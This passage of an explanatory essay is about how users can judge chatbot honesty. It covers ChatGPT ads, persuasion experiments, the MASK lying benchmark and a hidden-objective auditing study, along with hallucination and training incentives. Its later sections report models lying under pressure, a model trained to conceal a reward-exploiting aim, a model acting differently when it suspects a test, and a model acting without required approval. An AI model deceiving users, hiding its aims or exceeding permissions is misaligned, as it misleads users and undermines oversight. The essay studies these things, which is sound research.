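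*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model interprets the conversation to help choose ads, which OpenAI sells by auction. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this system runs separately from the one that writes the replies, and that advertising revenue was running at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August. The rules are still changing, and Southern (2026) counted four changes between March and August in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

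Google put ads in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). But in January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, Fortune reported in *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Snyder writes in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that OpenAI's biggest competitors presented themselves as ad-free and ran Super Bowl commercials that portrayed ads as a threat to the integrity of chatbots.

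*Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that ads give a chatbot's developer a "second customer", whose interests may differ from the user's. This motive is the company's, whatever goals the chatbot may have. It could affect an answer if the company trained or instructed the chatbot to favour advertisers, but not if the ads only appear beside answers the chatbot would have given anyway.

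The company's motive to deceive is stronger for some answers than for others. An advertiser may pay a lot to influence which hotel a chatbot recommends but nothing to influence the date it gives for a battle, so a user has more reason to doubt the hotel recommendation. OpenAI also has a reason to keep its answers honest, because users might leave if they stopped trusting the answers.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT's ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. It has an obvious interest in that finding, but an outside audit supports its promise to keep ads clearly separate from answers. The researchers used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This separation doesn't show whether the ads influence the answers. To test that, researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with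 and without ads and compare how often ChatGPT recommends the advertisers' products.

The separation may matter less in "Sponsored Agents", a format that OpenAI started testing in September and introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business, and that chatbot is in much the same position as the car salesman.

### Whether users notice the steering

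Experimenters have also built chatbots that promote products in their answers, which OpenAI says ChatGPT does not do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, and used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five language models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows how many of the books they named were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

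| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly named the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

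Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade people made a large difference. Only 22.3% of participants in the third row noticed any bias. Those who did named the right books 80.1% of the time, so the promotion was easy to identify once somebody thought to look for it. Truth-default theory would predict this pattern.

Users who watch for excessive praise may also miss the more effective tactics. The chatbots almost always praised sponsored books, but participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly.

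The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. People who ignored them were not necessarily foolish, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average. But when participants learned the full purpose of the experiment, the share who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by about 5 points, and it fell just as much among those who had seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without realising that the chatbot was arguing for the sponsor.

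A user can resist some steering without thinking about motives. *Just Ask for a Table* cites an earlier test in which most of 23 language models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. In the paper's own tests, adding the best of several short user prompts cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

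### What a label has to disclose

Since August 2026, European law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and how to persuade, and also told it to hide that goal.

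Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when people also saw the instructions. The instructions gave people a motive to consider, while the AI label added almost no information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

The two experiments differ too much to show that disclosing a motive works where a "Sponsored" label fails. One measured opinions on policy and the other a choice of book, and Salvi's participants were also warned that the chatbot would promote some products. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure revealed an instruction to conceal as well as the wish to persuade. The instruction may have put people off more, but their experiment can't separate the two effects.

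A warning can also lower trust without changing what people do, as sometimes happens with human advisers. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about the flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

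### Model, company or advertiser

Users who suspect a motive may attribute it to the chatbot, the company that runs it or the advertiser who pays. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone had no such effect on views of the campaign.

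Suspicion can also spread to systems that have done nothing wrong. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people trusted AI in general less by the end of the experiment, when everyone had learned of the chatbot's hidden incentive. This was true whether or not they had seen the interface that exposed its tactics. Patients may have reacted similarly to news about payments to doctors.

Interviews and small surveys suggest that users readily think of advertisers when they consider a chatbot's motives. Participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) suspected that companies could pay for a chatbot to cite their websites, as they do for a place in search results. On factual questions, though, they trusted the cited links regardless of the site. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), seven people tried a chatbot that gave shopping advice.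 One saw no "agenda" in its answers, while two thought that a commercial version might steer them to more expensive products. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), more than a third of the comments raised trust and objectivity, and one respondent asked who would be responsible for false advertising.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, found that people attribute less responsibility to artificial agents than to human partners. People might therefore blame the company or the advertiser more when a chatbot misleads them, or they might blame nobody. Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone the same biased recommendation, varying whether the chatbot's maker, a shop or an advertiser had asked for it, and then asking people how much they trusted each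 of these parties and the chatbot's other answers.

Whom a user blames affects what else she doubts. If she blames the advertiser, she may distrust one brand of car but still accept the chatbot's other recommendations. If she blames the company, she has reason to doubt the chatbot's advice on any product somebody might pay to promote. If she blames the chatbot itself, she may also start to doubt its arithmetic, even though no advertiser has a reason to change it.

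## Judging an AI system whose goals cannot be seen

A user who suspects that an advertiser has paid for a chatbot's recommendation can guess what the advertiser wants, because companies want sales. She has much less to go on if she wonders what the chatbot itself is aiming at. To judge honesty by motive, a listener needs to know four things, and the buyer of a used car knows most of them about the salesman:

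- what the speaker wants: he wants his commission;
- which statement would serve that aim: "it runs beautifully" will help to sell the car;
- whether the speaker sees this too: he has surely noticed that praise sells cars;
- whether the speaker's honesty responds to incentives: he might lie for £200, though some salesmen wouldn't.

If the salesman would never lie for money, his commission is no reason to doubt him. If he doesn't know that the engine is cracked, he isn't lying when he praises it.

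People rarely have all this information about a speaker, so they fill the gaps by imagining themselves in the speaker's place. Bond's judges, for example, could easily imagine wanting to stop watching a clock. This works because people are fairly alike. The method is much less reliable for an AI system, which doesn't get bored or need money for rent. Its goals may be opaque, meaning that nobody can infer them from its words, its setting or its makers' intentions.

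### Giving a model a reason to say something false

Researchers can partly get round this problem by supplying the incentive themselves. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 test cases that give a language model a reason to say something false. Each case concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020.

The researchers ask the model about the same fact in two ways. One is a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where a false answer would serve somebody's purpose. In an invented example, the model acts as press officer for a politician who has boasted that poverty has almost vanished, and a journalist asks for the figure. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally. If the model gives the same answer three times, and its answers to related questions are consistent with it, they treat that answer as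 the model's belief. They count the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, but not if the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief.

This separates dishonesty from ignorance. A model that always puts the poverty rate at 4%, and gives the journalist the same figure, is wrong but honest.

People still dispute whether language models believe anything, and Ren and colleagues use "belief" only for answers that stay consistent. They chose cases in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, rather than testing for an intention to deceive. As a check, they asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers without the earlier pressure. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the researchers' verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases.

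The table shows some of the original results, from early 2025. All the models in it are now old.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Dodged or had no consistent belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% |

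A low rate of lying can be misleading. The last model in the table is tiny and lied least, but it was also hardly ever honest, because it seldom gave a clear answer that either matched or contradicted a belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more often. This tendency was weaker but still present when the researchers left out cases where a model had no belief.

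An incentive visible in the prompt therefore helps to predict false statements. But the percentages don't show how often these models lied to ordinary users. Scale Labs' *MASK*, which describes the benchmark and ranks models on it, reports that the prompt writers were trying to make seven particular models lie. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts simply told the model to take a false position, and in the disinformation category about half did. Such an instruction is more an order than a temptation, and a model that follows it resembles a copywriter who drafts a false advertisement for a client.

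The user often can't see the incentive, either. In the largest category, the model privately receives the true facts and encouragement to give the user a false account. The researcher reads the facts and the encouragement, but the user sees only the reply, like the people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment who talked to a campaign's chatbot without seeing its instructions.

MASK also cannot measure how often a model lies without a motive, because it treats the model's neutral answers as its beliefs. A model that told the same lie under pressure and in a neutral setting would appear to be honestly mistaken. The method would therefore miss an aim that the model brought to every conversation, because it relies on the incentive changing from one prompt to another.

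### The same pressure on different models

Even a listener who knew the exact incentive would need to know how the particular model responds to it. In October 2026, the share of cases without a lie on Scale Labs' ranking ranged from 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% when it reasoned at length before answering, while a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 45%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% with extended reasoning and 72% without it. The scores count evasive answers as honest, so a model may have told the truth in fewer cases than its score suggests.

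Even a single model can respond differently to the same pressure. When Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o each pressure prompt ten times, it lied at least once in 63.0% of cases, compared with 44.5% when they gave each prompt once. A user who got one honest answer therefore couldn't assume the next would be honest.

Newer models have mostly scored better, but the improvement has not been steady. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of figures from Claude's developer, gives honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* reported that Mythos 5.1 had a lower rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It more readily wrote conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, when the instructions steered it that way. In its written reasoning, it identified these claims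 as false but described the request as "low-harm".

The senders in Gneezy's game also lied more often when a lie cost the receiver less. The resemblance gives a user some idea of where to expect false statements, but she can't know what a model will treat as harmless. She also can't assume that the model is dishonest in general, because Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task, and flattered users less.

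A test may itself give a model a reason to behave well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audits of a later model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The audits were separate from MASK, but the same doubt applies to any honesty score, because a model may answer honestly in a test due to an incentive that is absent when an ordinary user asks.

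### A model trained to conceal an aim

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a language model's aim when no prompt reveals it. They gave the model the aim themselves so that they would know the right answer.

The aim concerned reward models, which are AI systems that developers use to score another model's answers during training, roughly as human raters would. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models have flaws, so an answer can score well without being good. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents describing such flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and not to disclose what it was doing.

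The model went on to exploit flaws mentioned in the documents that the researchers had never rewarded it for exploiting. This is the best evidence that it had learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just separate habits.

Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. Three of them discovered the aim. The useful evidence came from the training data, prompts designed to draw out unusual behaviour, and a sparse autoencoder, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find the aim.

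An ordinary user is in the same position as that fourth team, except that she has no reason to investigate. If she asks for a soup recipe and gets one with chocolate in it, she will probably think it is a mistake or an odd taste. Even if she had been told that the model was trying to please reward models, she could not have predicted the chocolate, because the link between the two came from documents the researchers had made up. Knowing a speaker's goal therefore helps a listener little unless she also knows how the speaker expects to achieve it.

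The audit is encouraging about the tools, but an aim that nobody planted may be harder to find than it suggests. Marks and colleagues' training data contained documents that more or less explained the behaviour, and a goal that a model picked up by accident might leave no such evidence. But it might also be easier to notice, since nobody would have trained the model to keep quiet about it. The experiment shows that talking to a model may not be enough to find out whether it has a hidden aim. It doesn't show that models in ordinary use have one.

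### Confident falsehoods without an aim

Many false statements from AI systems can be explained without a hidden aim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Nobody gains from a wrong birthday, so a listener who looked only for a motive to deceive would have no reason to doubt these answers.

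MASK would not count them as lies. The model gave a different date each time, so by that benchmark's standard it had no belief to contradict.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of documents. They show that it will make errors even if every document is accurate, by comparing this task with an easier one. Imagine a classifier that sees an even mixture of true statements and random errors and has to say which are which. Producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, which leads to this rule:

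share of errors produced ≥ 2 × share misclassified − (number of true statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text, and it is usually small after the first stage. Suppose a model used as a classifier would get 20% of birthday statements wrong, and δ is 0.01. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the fraction in brackets is about 0.003. The model should then produce errors at least about 39% of the time (0.4 − 0.003 − 0.01).

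A birthday is hard to classify because no pattern connects it with anything else about the person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A user therefore has more reason to doubt an obscure date than a famous one, although no one has a motive to misstate either.

One can even define these errors without using the idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is any statement contained in the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. Hallucinating in this sense is very different from lying, which requires a speaker to say something he thinks is false.

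In the second stage, developers adjust the model to make it more useful and measure their progress with tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

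They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the required confidence is t, the penalty is t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is 1 point at 50% and 9 points at 90%. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
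|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |

Without a penalty, a model that is almost certainly wrong still does better by answering. With a penalty of 9 points, answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% sure. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, people answered questions about films under the middle rule, with each point worth 10 cents. Those who had a chatbot's help answered far too often, so a good scoring rule doesn't guarantee good judgment.

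Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, and an explanation that blames the whole field's tests is convenient for a company whose products make things up. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so their interest matters mainly for the claim that these tests are a main reason the problem has lasted, which the arithmetic alone can't establish. Researchers could test that claim by training two copies of a model under different scoring rules and comparing how often they bluff.

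Some developers already report scores that penalise mistakes. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and counting an abstention as zero. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same. A user who saw only that score wouldn't know that the newer model was more likely to give her a wrong answer.

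Motive can still be useful evidence when most errors have no motive behind them, but a user who looks only for motives will miss most of the errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 recommend products. Ten of the recommendations are false because of an advertiser's influence, and 90 of the other 950 answers are false because of ordinary errors. The user is right to be more suspicious of the recommendations, since 20% of them are false, compared with under 10% of the rest. But if she doubts only the recommendations, she will accept 90 of the 100 false answers.

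### What training rewards and what a model learns

Developers choose what to reward in training, but they may not know what goal, if any, the model ends up with, because different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.

For example, suppose a developer rewards answers that users rate highly, and users like a chatbot to agree with them unless they later discover they were wrong. The table shows three goals a model might learn and how it might behave with each.

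| Learned goal | User is right | User is wrong and will find out | User is wrong and won't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | Agrees | Corrects her | Corrects her |
| Win her approval | Agrees | Corrects her | Agrees |
| Agree with everyone | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

A developer who looks only at conversations like those in the first two columns can rule out the last goal, but can't tell a truthful model from one that seeks approval. Those two models behave differently only when the user is wrong and won't find out, which is when she most needs the truth.

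Training incentives are still useful evidence. A person who knows that developers reward approval can predict that a chatbot will be too agreeable, whether it has learned either of the last two goals or has no goals at all. Ren and colleagues cite research from 2022 which found that language models change their answers to suit different audiences. A user can therefore give less weight to a chatbot's agreement when she has already told it what she thinks, or ask her question without revealing her opinion. She can do this without knowing what goals the chatbot has, if any, just as a buyer can discount a salesman's praise without knowing how much he cares about money.

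Some evidence also suggests that researchers can measure what a model favours. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes, some honest (such as returning a lost wallet) and some dishonest (such as falsifying a financial report). Models that valued the honest outcomes more highly lied less often on MASK. The correlation was moderate, and it doesn't show that the preferences caused the honesty, since the same training could have produced both. A model trained to conceal an aim, like the one in Marks and colleagues' audit, might also give misleading answers about its preferences.

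A known training incentive can have effects that the developer did not intend. Suppose a developer lowers a model's score whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Someone who knew only that the penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts would probably expect a more honest model, but could be wrong.

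It is also easy to infer the wrong goal from a model's behavior. For example, a model might report on a task without mentioning that a missing file had blocked part of the work. This would look like an attempt to hide a failure if an employee did it, but the model could equally have a habit of writing reports that sound complete, which training might reward without anyone intending it. If the omissions stopped once someone told the model to mention obstacles, that would fit a habit fairly well, but the model might still have been trying to hide failures until it was told to report them.

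Even developers, who have far more evidence than users, face this difficulty. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to act without required approval, which might suggest that it wanted more control. But it was also slightly less inclined to explore the limits of its permissions when the task gave it no reason to. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model was overeager to finish its tasks rather than seeking control for its own sake. A user who saw only one of the unapproved actions could not have made that comparison, and might reasonably have concluded that the model was seeking control.
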